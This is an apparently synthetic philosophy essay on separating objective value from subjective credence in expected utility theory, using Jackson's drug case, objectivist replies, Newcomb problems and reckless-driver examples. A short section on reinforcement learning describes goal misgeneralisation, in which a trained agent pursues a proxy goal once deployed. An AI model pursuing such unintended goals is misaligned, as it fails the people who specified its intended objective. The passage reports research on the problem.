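# Separating objective value from subjective credence in the goals and beliefs of artificial agents

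## What are credences, values and expected utility?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent ought to choose when it is unsure what its acts will lead to. An agent is anything that chooses between acts, such as a person, a company's board or a computer program. In the standard theory, whether a choice is good depends on how good or desirable each possible outcome is and how likely the agent thinks each outcome is. Philosophers call this degree of belief a credence and write it as a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true).

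Values and credences can come from different sources. On one influential account of right action, the goodness of outcomes is set by an ideal ranking that does not depend on what the agent wants, while the probabilities are the agent's own, including any mistaken ones. This division matters in practice for artificial agents, because designers often specify a goal and leave the system to learn what the world is like. Both the philosophical dispute and the engineering rely on the same simple calculation of expected utility.

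### One choice and two ways to reverse it

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses the example of choosing whether to take an umbrella on a long walk. The walker can end up wet, dry but carrying an umbrella, or dry without one. Suppose the utilities, the numbers attached to these outcomes, are 0, 5 and 10 respectively. Suppose also that the walker's credence that it will rain is 0.6. The credence that it will not rain is then 0.4, since the two must add up to 1.

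Taking the umbrella yields 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it yields 0 with probability 0.6 and 10 with probability 0.4, an average of 4, so the walker should take it.

If the forecast improves and the walker's credence in rain falls to 0.4, leaving the umbrella is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The advice changes to leaving it, although the walker's tastes are the same. The advice can also change when the credence stays at 0.6 but the tastes differ. If getting wet is worth 2, staying dry with the umbrella 4 and staying dry without it 8, then taking the umbrella is worth 4 and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker should again leave it.

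| Case | Credence in rain | Utility of wet / dry with umbrella / dry without | Taking it | Leaving it | Better act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.6 | 0 / 5 / 10 | 5 | 4 | take |
| New credence | 0.4 | 0 / 5 / 10 | 5 | 6 | leave |
| New utilities | 0.6 | 2 / 4 / 8 | 4 | 4.4 | leave |

With the original utilities, the umbrella is worth carrying if the walker's credence in rain is above 1/2. With the new ones, the credence must be above 2/3. The utilities determine this threshold, and the walker's choice then depends on whether their credence exceeds it.

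The general rule is the expected utility formula:

EU(A) = Σ P(o given A) × U(o), summed over every possible outcome o

In words: take each outcome that act A might have, multiply its utility by its probability given the act, and add up the results. Expected utility theory recommends the act with the highest total. (Decision theorists disagree about how to read "given the act" in cases where an act is evidence about something it does not cause. Carrying an umbrella neither causes rain nor is a sign of it, so the dispute makes no difference here.)

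One argument for multiplying credences by values and adding the results appeals to the long run. If a gambler makes the same independent bet many times, the average winnings per bet are overwhelmingly likely to be close to the expected value of a single bet. This argument is good for casino bets but weaker for choosing a career, which most people do only a few times, under different conditions each time. Defenders of the theory therefore also rely on a second argument, discussed below, based on the structure of rational preference.

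The formula keeps belief and desire apart only if outcomes are described in enough detail. Most everyday wants depend partly on beliefs. The lecture notes *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* give the example of wanting a hammer to hang a picture, which depends partly on a belief about what hammers do. Leonard Savage's 1954 theory, the best-known version of expected utility, deals with this by separating states of the world, which the agent has beliefs about, from outcomes, which the agent cares about for their own sake. In his theory, "I have a bathing suit" is not an outcome, because a suit is worth more on a trip to the beach than to the tennis courts, but "I bring a bathing suit to the beach" can be one.

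### Why a ranking is not enough

Both sets of utilities in the umbrella case rank staying dry without the umbrella first, staying dry with it second, and getting wet last. Yet they lead to opposite advice at the same credence. A ranking alone is therefore not enough to guide a choice under risk. The theory also requires the sizes of the gaps between outcomes, for instance whether getting wet is much worse than carrying an umbrella or only slightly worse.

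In 1926 Frank Ramsey found a way to measure gaps in desirability, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern later took up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates it with holidays. Suppose someone likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. We offer them a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and adjust the chance of Cardiff until the lottery and a sure trip to Bangkok seem equally attractive to them. If that chance is 3/4, Bangkok is three quarters of the way up the scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. By the same test, being dry with an umbrella is halfway up the walker's scale under the first set of utilities and a third of the way up under the second.

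The lottery fixes Bangkok's position between Amsterdam and Cardiff, but the utilities of those two can be any numbers, as long as Cardiff's is higher. With Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok gets 0.75. With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, it gets 4. The two scales carry the same information, just as 10 degrees Celsius and 50 degrees Fahrenheit are the same temperature. Decision theorists therefore call a utility function unique up to scale and zero point, or "up to positive linear transformation", meaning that multiplying all the utilities by a positive number and adding a constant doesn't change which act the theory recommends. For example, doubling the walker's original utilities and adding 3 changes the scores of the two acts from 5 and 4 to 13 and 11, so taking the umbrella still scores higher.

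Because the zero and the unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, a utility of 10 has no meaning on its own, and one person's 10 can't be compared with another's. Two people may rank the three cities in the same order, and be indifferent at the same odds in the lottery, even though one would be delighted with Cardiff and the other finds it merely the least bad of the three.

### What the numbers measure

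On one reading, utility measures how good an outcome is. Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill took this to depend on pleasure and the absence of pain. The philosopher John Broome takes utility to measure betterness in general, so an outcome with higher utility is objectively better, whatever the chooser prefers. An agent can then be wrong about utilities, just as it can be wrong about the weather.

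On the other reading, utility is a number that theorists reconstruct from an agent's preferences using a representation theorem. Such a theorem shows that if the agent's preferences among uncertain prospects obey certain axioms (such as that whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C), then some assignment of utilities represents the agent as maximising expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1944 theorem starts from lotteries with known chances and recovers only the utilities. Savage's theorem recovers the agent's credences as well, though how far preferences fix a single pair of credences and utilities is disputed. Elliott, in *A Representation Theorem for Frequently Irrational Agents*, points out that these theorems seem to apply to highly idealised subjects, whose degrees of belief are perfectly coherent and infinitely precise.

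The advice to "maximise expected utility" means different things under different interpretations of utility. Thoma's handbook chapter *Decision Theory* explains what it means if utilities are mere constructions. An agent whose preferences obey the axioms need only act on those preferences, and an agent whose preferences violate the axioms has no utility function to maximise, so the advice amounts to a demand for coherent preferences. Other theorists hold that utility is the strength of a person's desire, a real psychological quantity that even a person with incoherent preferences has. On their view, the advice goes beyond coherence, but it still depends on what the person happens to want.

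*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* uses an example to show that utility, as a measure of desire, can differ greatly from goodness. A person in an abusive relationship, manipulated into degrading acts, may be doing exactly what best serves her strong desire to please her partner. If utility measures what motivates her, her reasoning from desires to acts may be faultless. The fault is in the desires themselves, and a measure of those desires gives no grounds for criticising them.

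The goodness reading has its own difficulty. Even if everyone agrees that the goodness of an outcome is its total welfare, it does not follow that twice the welfare has twice the utility, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* explains. Suppose the choice is between a sure 50 units of welfare and an even chance of 110 units or nothing. If utility equals welfare, the gamble has the higher expected utility, 55 to 50. If utility is the square root of welfare, the sure option does, by about 7.1 to 5.2. Both functions rank the outcomes in the same order, so even an ideal ranking of outcomes does not determine which option to choose without an attitude to risk.

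### What "objective" can mean

Writers on these topics use "objective" for at least three different things, and arguments go wrong when they slide from one to another.

In its strongest sense, "objective" means independent of all minds. Someone believes in objective value of this kind if they think the destruction of a species would be bad even if no creature had ever cared about it.

A ranking can also be objective in the weaker sense that the acting agent does not set it, though it may still depend on what somebody wants. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* mentions a board of directors asking how to raise shareholder value. The utilities come from the stipulated goal and the credences come from the directors' shared information, and neither has to match any single director's desires or beliefs.

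"Objective" can also refer to how things actually turn out. A walker with a credence of 0.6 in rain is sensible to take an umbrella, but if the day stays dry, leaving it at home would have been objectively better. The weather is the objective part of this example, since the value comes entirely from the walker's tastes. The entry on moral decision-making in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such verdicts fact-relative, and contrasts them with verdicts relative to the agent's beliefs or evidence.

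Separating objective value from subjective credence requires value to be objective only in a modest sense. An outcome's value is objective in this sense if it comes from a ranking that does not depend on what the acting agent wants or believes. A person can accept this without any opinion about value in a universe without minds. In the expected utility formula, the probabilities can be credences, physical chances or the degrees of belief that the evidence warrants, and the utilities can be preferences or degrees of betterness. Savage's theory uses subjective probabilities and subjective utilities, but the formula also allows subjective credences to be combined with an objective ranking.

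### The same parts in a machine

Reinforcement learning methods train a program, largely by trial and error, to collect as much reward as it can. The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. A maze experiment in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) has all the parts of one in a simple form.

A state is the situation at one moment, which here consists of the layout of the maze and the positions of the agent and the goal object, say a red cross. The actions are moves up, down, left and right. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state for a given present state and action. In the maze, a move into a wall leaves the agent where it was. The reward function assigns a number to each move, here +1 for reaching the goal object and −0.1 for every other move. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of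 each action in each state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier states or actions.

Training searches for the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. An agent that reaches the cross on its fifth move collects 1 − 4 × 0.1 = 0.6, and one that needs ten moves collects 0.1, so shorter routes earn more reward. In many problems a discount factor β between 0 and 1 also shrinks later rewards, and the quantity to maximise becomes the expected value of r₀ + βr₁ + β²r₂ and so on, where r₀ is the reward for the first step and r₁ the reward for the next. Murphy (2024) notes in *Reinforcement Learning* that this is an instance of maximising expected utility. The field calls the expected sum the "value function", which is confusing because the sum already includes probabilities and so corresponds to expected utility, not to a ranking of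 outcomes.

The reward function, then, plays the role of value, and the transition probabilities are the natural candidate for belief. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of methods for inferring what people want from what they do, treats rewards as preferences and transition probabilities as beliefs. That suits a human decision maker whom an economist assumes to understand the environment. It needs qualifying for a machine, because the true transition probabilities belong to the environment and, as Murphy says, the agent usually does not know them. The agent's beliefs are whatever it has in their place, such as a learned model of how the world responds, or a "belief state", a probability distribution over the situations it might be in, which it revises as observations arrive.

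Some learners have no such model. Q-learning, a common "model-free" method, stores one number for each action in each state, an estimate of the total reward to come, and adjusts these estimates slightly after every step. A low number for turning left may mean that the left-hand corridor leads somewhere poor or that it seldom leads anywhere, and we can't tell which from the number alone. A theorist can still write down a reward function and transition probabilities for the task, but the agent combines value and belief in each number it stores.

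The goal that a trained agent pursues can also differ from the reward that designers used in training. Reward shapes the agent's policy during training, and the policy then determines how the agent acts afterwards. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes how this difference can arise, a problem called goal misgeneralisation. A proxy goal may lead to much the same behaviour as the intended goal in the training environment but different behaviour elsewhere, so an agent that looked well trained pursues the proxy once it is in use.

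Brown and Young trained 108 agents, 12 of them on one goal object and 96 on one object and then another, and put each into mazes containing two objects, covering 276 different pairs. From the agents' choices they computed a score for every object, such that the difference between two scores gives the probability that the agent goes for one over the other. These scores are utilities in the reconstructed sense. They correctly predicted which object an agent would pick more often in about 90 per cent of the pairs held back for testing, which is surprising because nothing in training had required consistent preferences between objects. After retraining on a second object, agents still valued features of the first, even features that the second lacked. These are small networks in toy mazes, chosen so that the researchers could vary the training history systematically. Even in this simple setting,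 the latest reward function did not accurately describe the agent's goal.

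## How does decision theory divide rightness between ideal values and an agent's credences?

Jackson (1991), in *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection*, defends consequentialism, the view that what we ought to do depends on how good the consequences are. Consequentialists rank outcomes from worse to better, but they disagree about what the ranking requires of someone who can't tell which outcome her act will bring about. Jackson uses the expected utility formula to say what makes her act morally right, taking the values from the correct ranking and the credences from the agent herself.

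### Jackson's account

Decision theorists represent a person's desires by a preference function, which ranks states of affairs by how much the person wants them. Jackson uses the same kind of function to represent the desires a person should have. *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness* (Mason 2013) quotes his description of the value function as "telling us what, according to consequentialism, we ought to desire". A utilitarian's value function, for instance, ranks outcomes by total welfare, so on Jackson's reading utilitarianism implies that a person ought to want one outcome more than another exactly when it contains more welfare, whatever she actually wants.

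He treats beliefs differently, representing them with a subjective probability function. Heydari Fard (2018), in *Decision-Theoretic Consequentialism and the Desire-Luck Problem*, explains that this function covers what the agent does believe, even where she ought to believe something else. The agent ought to perform the act with the highest "expected moral utility", which is expected utility calculated with her own credences as the probabilities and the moral theory's value function in place of her own utilities.

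Suppose a nurse vaccinates a child from a batch that nobody knows is contaminated. If the nurse's credence in contamination was tiny, vaccinating the child was right, although it did harm. Another nurse withholds a vaccine from the same batch because she dislikes the child's parents. She acts wrongly even though she happens to spare the child an illness, because her credences favoured vaccination and the value function gives no weight to her dislike.

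Mason notes that "subjective probability function" can mean either the probabilities an agent actually assigns or those it would be rational to assign given the agent's other beliefs. For example, a gambler might believe that a roulette wheel is fair but feel, after five blacks in a row, that red is due. Betting on red may be right for him if his actual probabilities count, but not if only rational ones do, since earlier spins of a fair wheel don't affect the next. Mason is not certain which meaning Jackson intends.

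### Jill and the three drugs

Jackson's main example is a doctor, Jill, whose patient John has a minor but not trivial skin complaint. She can prescribe one of three drugs. Drug A will very probably relieve the condition without curing it completely. One of drugs B and C will cure John completely and the other will kill him, but Jill cannot tell which.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy assigns a utility of 100 to a complete cure, 90 to a partial cure and −100 to John's death. It treats the partial cure from drug A as certain. If Jill has a credence of 0.5 that drug B is the cure, she should value B at 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0. Drug C also scores 0 and drug A scores 90, so she ought to prescribe A.

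If p is her credence that B is the cure, the expected value of B is 100p − 100(1 − p), or 200p − 100. This exceeds 90 only when p is above 0.95.

| Jill's credence that B is the cure | Drug A | Drug B | Drug C | Right act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90 | 0 | 0 | A |
| 0.9 | 90 | 80 | −80 | A |
| 0.95 | 90 | 90 | −90 | A or B |
| 0.99 | 90 | 98 | −98 | B |

All four rows assign the same numerical values to the outcomes. Only Jill's credence differs, and that difference makes an otherwise reckless prescription the right one.

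The figure of 0.95 depends on the utilities, which are rather mild. Death is 200 below a complete cure, only twenty times the gap of 10 between a partial cure and a complete one. If death counts as −10,000 instead, Jill needs a credence above 0.999 before she may prescribe B.

An uncertain agent should not simply do whatever is most likely to be best, because that rule ignores how much is at stake. Jill is certain that either B or C would do better than drug A. Under that rule, she would reject A and choose between B and C, each of which has an even chance of being best. But compared with drug A, drug B gives John an even chance of gaining 10 or losing 190.

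Donald Regan had published a case with this structure in a note to his 1980 book *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, and Derek Parfit credited Regan when he used a similar one in an unpublished 1988 paper. Most later writers discuss Jackson's version.

Heydari Fard reads Jackson as saying that an act is also right whenever it has the best outcome, whatever the agent believed. That is hard to reconcile with Jill's case. If B happens to be the cure, Jill produces the best outcome by gambling on it, but Jackson's point is that she ought not to gamble. In the footnote Heydari Fard cites, Jackson does allow that someone can do the right thing for the wrong reason, but his example is an act that maximises expected moral utility and is done from some other motive.

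### Objectivist replies

Suppose B is in fact the cure. Objectivists hold that prescribing B is then the right act, even though Jill doesn't know it is the cure. G. E. Moore took this view in *Ethics* (1912). Fred Feldman discussed a case like Jill's in 1986 and still concluded that the doctor ought to prescribe whatever would actually be best. Mason, herself a prospectivist, concedes that the example alone gives someone like Feldman no reason to change his mind.

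Peter Graham defended objectivism in 2010 with an argument about advice. Suppose I have promised Kenneth to turn on a light at 6 p.m. All my evidence indicates that it is not yet 6, but you know that it is, and you tell me that I am obliged to turn on the light. What you say seems true. Graham concludes that obligations depend on the facts, because what you say would be false if they depended on my evidence. Mason replies that your remark is shorthand for a claim about what your own evidence supports. If a well-informed colleague told Jill to prescribe B, Jill would ask what the colleague knows rather than object that the advice is false given her own evidence. Mason's reading explains the exchange as well as Graham's does, so the way people give advice doesn't settle the matter.

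Graham agrees that Jill should prescribe drug A, but he describes this as doing something wrong to avoid the risk of doing something much worse. Mason thinks this view reduces to prospectivism. If degrees of wrongness have sizes, they work exactly like degrees of badness, and Jill can weigh them against her credences. If they can only be ranked, nobody can say how large a risk of serious wrongdoing is worth running to avoid a minor wrong, just as a walker who can only rank wet and dry walks cannot work out whether to take an umbrella. Graham and Mason therefore recommend the same drug, but disagree over whether to call the prescription right.

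Persson (2008), in *A Consequentialist Distinction between What We Ought to Do and Ought to Try*, proposes as a compromise that we ought to do what maximises actual value, but ought to try to do what maximises expected value. Persson argues that a consequentialist can consistently hold both claims, even though Jill is certain that trying to maximise expected value will most likely keep her from maximising actual value. But prescribing drug A takes no special effort, so if Jill tries to prescribe it, she will succeed. She will then have done what she ought not to do under the first claim, so she still has two conflicting answers about what to prescribe.

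What an agent ought to do may be two questions rather than one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adopts Andrew Sepielli's names for the two sides of this dispute. "Debaters" think "ought" has one meaning and argue about what it is, while "dividers" accept several legitimate meanings. Ordinary speech supports the dividers. Mason imagines that Jill, a doctor, later discovers that blood type determines which drug is the cure, and says the right thing would have been to prescribe B. Her patient could equally say that she did the right thing in playing safe. Jill is learning for next time and the patient is assessing his doctor, so they need not be contradicting each other.

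Michael Zimmerman, who gave prospectivism its name, finds this unsatisfactory. In *Living with Uncertainty* (2008), he argues that a conscientious person who asks what she ought to do wants a single answer. Telling Jill that she should prescribe the cure in one sense and the safe drug in another does not help her decide which to prescribe.

### Does the agent need a standard she can use?

Jackson objects that objectivism cannot guide anyone, because people can be guided only by what they are in some way aware of when they act. Jill's credences meet this condition, but the fact that B is the cure does not.

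Mason doubts that the complaint helps prospectivism much. An instruction that a reasonably sensible person could use may be unusable by the particular person who receives it. In the version of prospectivism she defends, the right act is the one that would be best given reasonable beliefs, reasonable probability estimates and a reasonable understanding of value. A doctor who reasons badly may be unable to work that out, so "do what a reasonable doctor would do" may be as useless to her as "prescribe the cure" is to Jill.

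Defining rightness entirely by the agent's own opinions doesn't solve the problem either. W. D. Ross proposed in 1939 that a person should set himself to do what he thinks is morally most suitable in the circumstances as he believes them to be. Mason imagines someone who asks for advice because she can't decide whether keeping a promise matters more than producing good consequences. Under Ross's principle, she should do what she thinks is right, but she has no settled view about what that is.

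Holly Smith (2011), in *The “Prospective View” of Obligation*, uses the Jill case to argue against prospectivism. She is responding to Zimmerman, who argues that a conscientious person never deliberately does what she believes to be wrong. He concludes that objectivism is false because a conscientious Jill would prescribe the safe drug, knowing that objectivism counts this as wrong.

Smith first attacks the premise about conscientiousness. Zimmerman allows that a conscientious person may risk doing wrong. If Jill's evidence about ethics makes it 0.99998 likely that objectivism is true, she should still prescribe the safe drug, even though she then runs a 0.99998 risk of acting wrongly. It is hard to see why that risk should be acceptable if certainty of acting wrongly never is.

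She then describes a second doctor, Harry, whose patient Renee has a moderately serious tremor. Harry can do nothing, prescribe treatment F, or prescribe treatment G. After any of the three, Renee might be cured or might lose the use of a limb. Harry has no idea of the probabilities, but a reliable senior colleague has told him that doing nothing does not have the highest expected value.

| Option | Worst outcome | Value of worst outcome | What Harry knows about its expected value |
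|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | tremor continues, right foot lost | −30 | not the highest |
| Treatment F | tremor continues, left hand lost | −110 | nothing |
| Treatment G | tremor continues, right hand lost | −160 | nothing |

It seems sensible for Harry to do nothing, which is also what he should do under the minimax rule of making the worst possible loss as small as possible. Harry is then in the same position under prospectivism as Jill is under objectivism. He does what he knows is wrong according to the theory, because he cannot tell which alternative is right according to it and one of them may be terrible. By Zimmerman's reasoning, we would have to reject prospectivism and adopt minimax as the true account of obligation. Smith calls this "a wild conclusion", especially since a doctor with even less information than Harry would provide a case against minimax in turn. She infers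 that arguments of this form cannot establish any theory of obligation.

Mason thinks Harry's case does not also damage Jackson's account, which uses the agent's own credences, because the colleague's remark leaves Harry unable to tell F from G. A simple calculation supports her. Smith suggests that on the colleague's probabilities doing nothing is worth −24 and treatment F is worth 7. Suppose treatment G is worth −100, and Harry knows all three figures but not which treatment is worth 7 and which is worth −100. If he thinks the two possibilities equally likely, his own estimate for each treatment is half of 7 − 100, or −46.5. Doing nothing, at −24, has the highest expected value by his own credences, so Jackson's account recommends it.

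Another objection does apply to Jackson's version. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells describe a firefighter who must enter a burning building through the left, middle or right door. On the way, she calculates each door's expected value from her credences about where the residents are and writes the results on a card, which she then loses. She remembers that the middle door scored 9, and that one side door scored 10 and the other 0, but not which was which. Everyone inside will die if she stops to recalculate. Her credences about the residents have not changed, so by those credences one of the side doors is still the best choice, yet she should plainly go through the middle door.

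Spencer and Wells suggest that she should maximise her expectation of the expected values. If she thinks each side door is equally likely to be the good one, that expectation is 9 for the middle door and 5 for each of the others. But an agent could lose track of those figures too, and would then need an expectation of them, and so on. A standard based on the agent's own credences is more accessible to her than one based on the facts, but she may still be unable to apply it in the time she has.

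Mason therefore drops the appeal to guidance and argues from the nature of goodness. She imagines a tennis player who can choose a strategy that is sure to win many points but lose the match, or gamble on one of two others, one of which would win the match and the other lose it badly. The player should gamble, because points in a lost match are worth nothing. In medicine, by contrast, every difference in how well off the patient is matters, and a partly cured patient is much better off than a dead one. If rightness rests on amounts of goodness, Mason argues, it must take account of the risk of ending up with very little.

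This explains why almost everyone wants Jill to prescribe drug A, and it is a better argument than the appeal to guidance. But it doesn't work for every theory, because Mason grants that an uncertain agent has no second-best to settle for if rightness means obeying an absolute rule and every breach is equally wrong. An objectivist can also accept everything Mason says about what Jill should choose and still reserve the word "right" for drug B. Mason replies that we already have the word "best" for drug B.

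### Favouring family and friends

The "nearest and dearest" in Jackson's title are family and friends. Most people devote most of their care to a handful of others, and few of us think this is wrong. An impartial consequentialist ranking counts everyone's welfare equally, so it seems to imply that such partiality is wrong. Bernard Williams had argued that consequentialism conflicts with moral convictions as basic as this one.

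Jackson keeps the ranking of outcomes impartial and uses the agent's credences to explain why she should favour people close to her. We usually know far better how our acts will affect people close to us than how they will affect strangers. Suppose that a well-chosen present is worth 10 units of welfare to whoever receives it and a badly chosen one is worth nothing. A woman has a credence of 0.9 that she can choose well for her sister and 0.3 that she can choose well for a stranger, so she expects to do 9 units of good by buying for her sister and 3 by buying for the stranger. She ought to buy for her sister, even though she gives their welfare equal weight.

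Michael Smith replies with a case that removes the difference in knowledge. In *Consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection*, a man called Bloggs can give $100 to his child or to a stranger. Bloggs believes that the stranger would buy something of slightly greater benefit, and that the consequences are otherwise the same. He still gives the money to his child, because he cares more about his child than about the stranger, as most parents do. His credences favour the stranger, so they can't explain the gift.

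Bloggs acts wrongly on Jackson's account if the ranking of outcomes is impartial. A consequentialist can accept that and say that parents are usually right to favour their children because they usually know them best. But then the permission depends on parents knowing less about strangers, and it shrinks as they learn more. Many people would say that Bloggs may favour his child even with full information. The values have to change to allow that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that an outcome can include the identity of the agent, so a ranking could put a benefit to Bloggs's child higher when Bloggs is the one choosing. Such a ranking would still not depend on what Bloggs wants or believes, though each parent would have a different one.

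### Can every option have an objective value?

The argument about Jill assumes that each of her options has an objective value, meaning that there is a fact about which drug would be best, whether or not anyone knows it. In *Objective Value Is Always Newcombizable*, Ahmed and Spencer (2019) argue that one of the two main forms of expected utility theory is incompatible with options having objective values.

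The two forms disagree about Newcomb's problem. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take either the opaque box alone or both. A reliable predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box yesterday if he predicted that she would take it alone, and otherwise left it empty. Spencer (2019), in *Rational Monism and Rational Pluralism*, writes the two theories' formulas as follows:

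Evidential: V(a) = Σ C(k given a) × u(a and k)

Causal: U(a) = Σ C(k) × u(a and k)

C is the agent's credence and u is her utility. Each k is a hypothesis about how the things she cares about depend causally on her choice. In this case, the two hypotheses are that the million is in the box and that it isn't.

Evidential decision theory uses the agent's credence in each hypothesis given that she makes the choice. Suppose the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time. Taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000, so she should take one box by this theory. Causal decision theory uses her credence in each hypothesis as it stands, because nothing she does now can change what is in the box. Whatever that credence is, taking both boxes is worth exactly $1,000 more.

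*One-boxing and objective consequentialism* (Schwarz) applies Newcomb's problem to the view that an agent ought to choose the act that would lead to the best outcome given all the facts, known and unknown. In this version, the boxes hold units of moral value and the agent has perfect consequentialist values. Taking both boxes would lead to a better outcome whatever the opaque box contains, so she knows that she objectively ought to take both. But according to evidential decision theory, she is irrational if she does. Schwarz grants that this is not a contradiction, but he finds it unappealing that a morally perfect agent could be irrational for doing what she knows she morally ought to do.

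Ahmed and Spencer argue for a stronger result, that anyone who accepts evidential decision theory must deny that options have objective values. Suppose that options do have them. An agent who is certain that one option has the highest objective value must then, they argue, be rationally permitted to choose it, but evidential decision theory sometimes forbids that choice. They think an argument from Newcomb's problem itself fails, and they rely instead on the more general claim in their title, that a conflict like Newcomb's can arise whatever objective value consists in. One of them is inclined to respond by giving up objective values for options, and the other by giving up evidential decision theory.

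Much of the argument depends on the principle about certainty, and a similar principle has been disputed. Spencer (2023), in *Can It Be Irrational to Knowingly Choose the Best?*, calls it a platitude that an agent may always knowingly choose her best option. Gallow, in *It Can Be Irrational to Knowingly Choose the Best*, answers that causal decision theory violates this platitude too. In one version of his example, Casey chooses between envelopes c and d. A fairy godmother whom he knows to be accurate put $1 in c if she predicted c, or $100 in d if she predicted d, and left the other envelope empty. Casey knows, with a credence of 0.99, that he will choose c, and so knows that c is the better envelope. But the expected value of c is 0.99 × $1 = $0.99, while that of d is 0.01 × $100 = $1, so under causal decision theory he should choose d. Gallow compares this to buying insurance that you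 know you won't need. Knowledge leaves a small chance of error, which can matter when the stakes are high.

This does not refute Ahmed and Spencer, because their principle requires certainty. If Casey were certain that he would choose c, he would also be certain of what the envelopes contain, and causal decision theory would permit him to choose c.

Ahmed and Spencer's result doesn't affect how Jackson separates values from credences. Both formulas multiply utilities by the agent's credences, and evidential and causal decision theorists alike can take those utilities from an ideal ranking of outcomes. But if Ahmed and Spencer are right, the evidential theorist can't also say that each option has an objective value. Without such values, objectivists have no fact about which act is right, and we can no longer say that Jill knows drug A is not her best option.

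## Why idealise an agent's values but not its beliefs?

Jackson takes values from the correct moral theory and credences from the agent herself, but other combinations are possible. Mason begins her paper with a driver approaching a familiar junction in the middle of the night. Other cars are rare there, and the driver would probably see one if it came. Speeding through could get her home in time to send an email before the London stock exchange opens, which might save many people a lot of money. But a crash would probably kill someone. Whether she may speed through depends on whose beliefs, probabilities and values we use to judge her.

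### Actual, reasonable or correct

Mason separates beliefs about the situation, such as how much of the other road is visible, from probabilities, such as the chance of missing a car. Values are the third component. For each of the three, we can use the agent's own, those a reasonable person in her position would have, or the correct ones. That makes 27 possible standards, of which philosophers have defended only a few. For example, *An Objectivist's Guide to Subjective Value* (Oddie and Menzies 1992) combines objective value with objective probabilities.

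| Author | Beliefs | Probabilities | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ross (1939) | actual | actual | actual |
| Jackson | actual | actual or reasonable | correct |
| Zimmerman | reasonable | reasonable | reasonable |
| Mason | reasonable | reasonable | reasonable |
| Oddie and Menzies | no separate role | correct | correct |
| Moore | correct | correct | correct |

Zimmerman and Mason get the same entries, though Zimmerman refers to the evidence available to the agent. Mason requires reasonableness rather than perfect rationality, partly because perfectly rational agents would never get into many of the situations in which real people have to choose.

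The standards can give different verdicts on the same act. Suppose that, on the correct ranking, sending the email in time is worth 1, stopping at the junction is worth 0 and a crash is worth −10,000. Speeding is then the better choice only if the probability of a crash is below about 1 in 10,000. The driver's own estimate is 1 in 100,000, a reasonable estimate would be 1 in 1,000, and in fact no car is coming. Speeding has an expected value of about 0.9 on her own estimate and −9 on the reasonable one, and its actual value is 1. It is therefore right by Moore's standard, and by Jackson's if her actual probabilities count, but wrong by Mason's.

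### Two reckless drivers

This driver, Ana, has good values but a recklessly low estimate of the risk. A second driver, Ben, correctly puts the risk at 1 in 1,000, but he cares so little about other people that he values a crash at only −100. Each driver's own numbers give speeding a score of about 0.9, so both speed.

| Driver | Credence in a crash | Driver's own value for a crash | Speeding, by the driver's own numbers | Speeding, by the driver's credence and the correct values |
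|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 in 100,000 | −10,000 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Ben | 1 in 1,000 | −100 | 0.9 | −9 |

Ana and Ben behave identically and put other people in the same danger. Yet if actual credences count, Jackson's account implies that Ana acts rightly and Ben wrongly. Ana's credence and Ben's value are each off by a factor of 100, so we need a reason why the error matters in a value but not in a credence.

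One reason is that a moral theory is about what is worth wanting. Utilitarianism ranks outcomes by welfare and has no implications about how many cars are on the road. If Ben could supply his own values, utilitarianism would make no difference to what he ought to do, and any competent egoist would act rightly. Mason reports that Zimmerman finds it absurd to let people's own moral opinions settle their obligations. If they did, people could discover their duties by introspection, those with no opinion would have no duties, and even Hitler would have acted rightly if he was sincere.

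This is a good reason for correcting Ben's values, but it doesn't show that we should leave Ana's credences alone. Jackson's reason for doing so, in a remark quoted by Heydari Fard, is that people have to act on the information they already have, not on what they may learn later or what somebody else knows.

The obvious retort is that Ben can't act from a concern he doesn't have. There is a difference between the two cases, though. Ben may know perfectly well that morality gives great weight to other people's lives, and he can stop at the junction without caring about them. Someone who lacks a piece of information usually can't work out what it would have told her to do. But this answer fails if Ben also has no idea what the correct ranking is, since he is then as badly placed as someone who lacks a fact. (What to do when one is unsure about value itself is a problem of its own.)

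The appeal to available information also fits Ana's case poorly. She could see how dark it was and how little of the other road was visible, but she misjudged what she saw. She had the information she needed for a reasonable estimate, so the argument seems to support Mason's standard over Jackson's. Jackson could say that someone who misjudges her evidence can't tell at the time that she is doing so. But it isn't clear exactly what sort of availability matters. Sepielli, in *Subjective Normativity and Action Guidance*, agrees that people who are uncertain of the facts can't guide their acts by objective norms, suitably understood, but thinks that nobody has satisfactorily explained why.

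The way people ordinarily assign blame gives Jackson some further support. They often excuse someone who didn't know, but hardly ever someone who didn't care. Not bothering to look is also a weak excuse, though, so people excuse innocent ignorance but not every credence an agent happens to have.

### Absurd beliefs and unlucky desires

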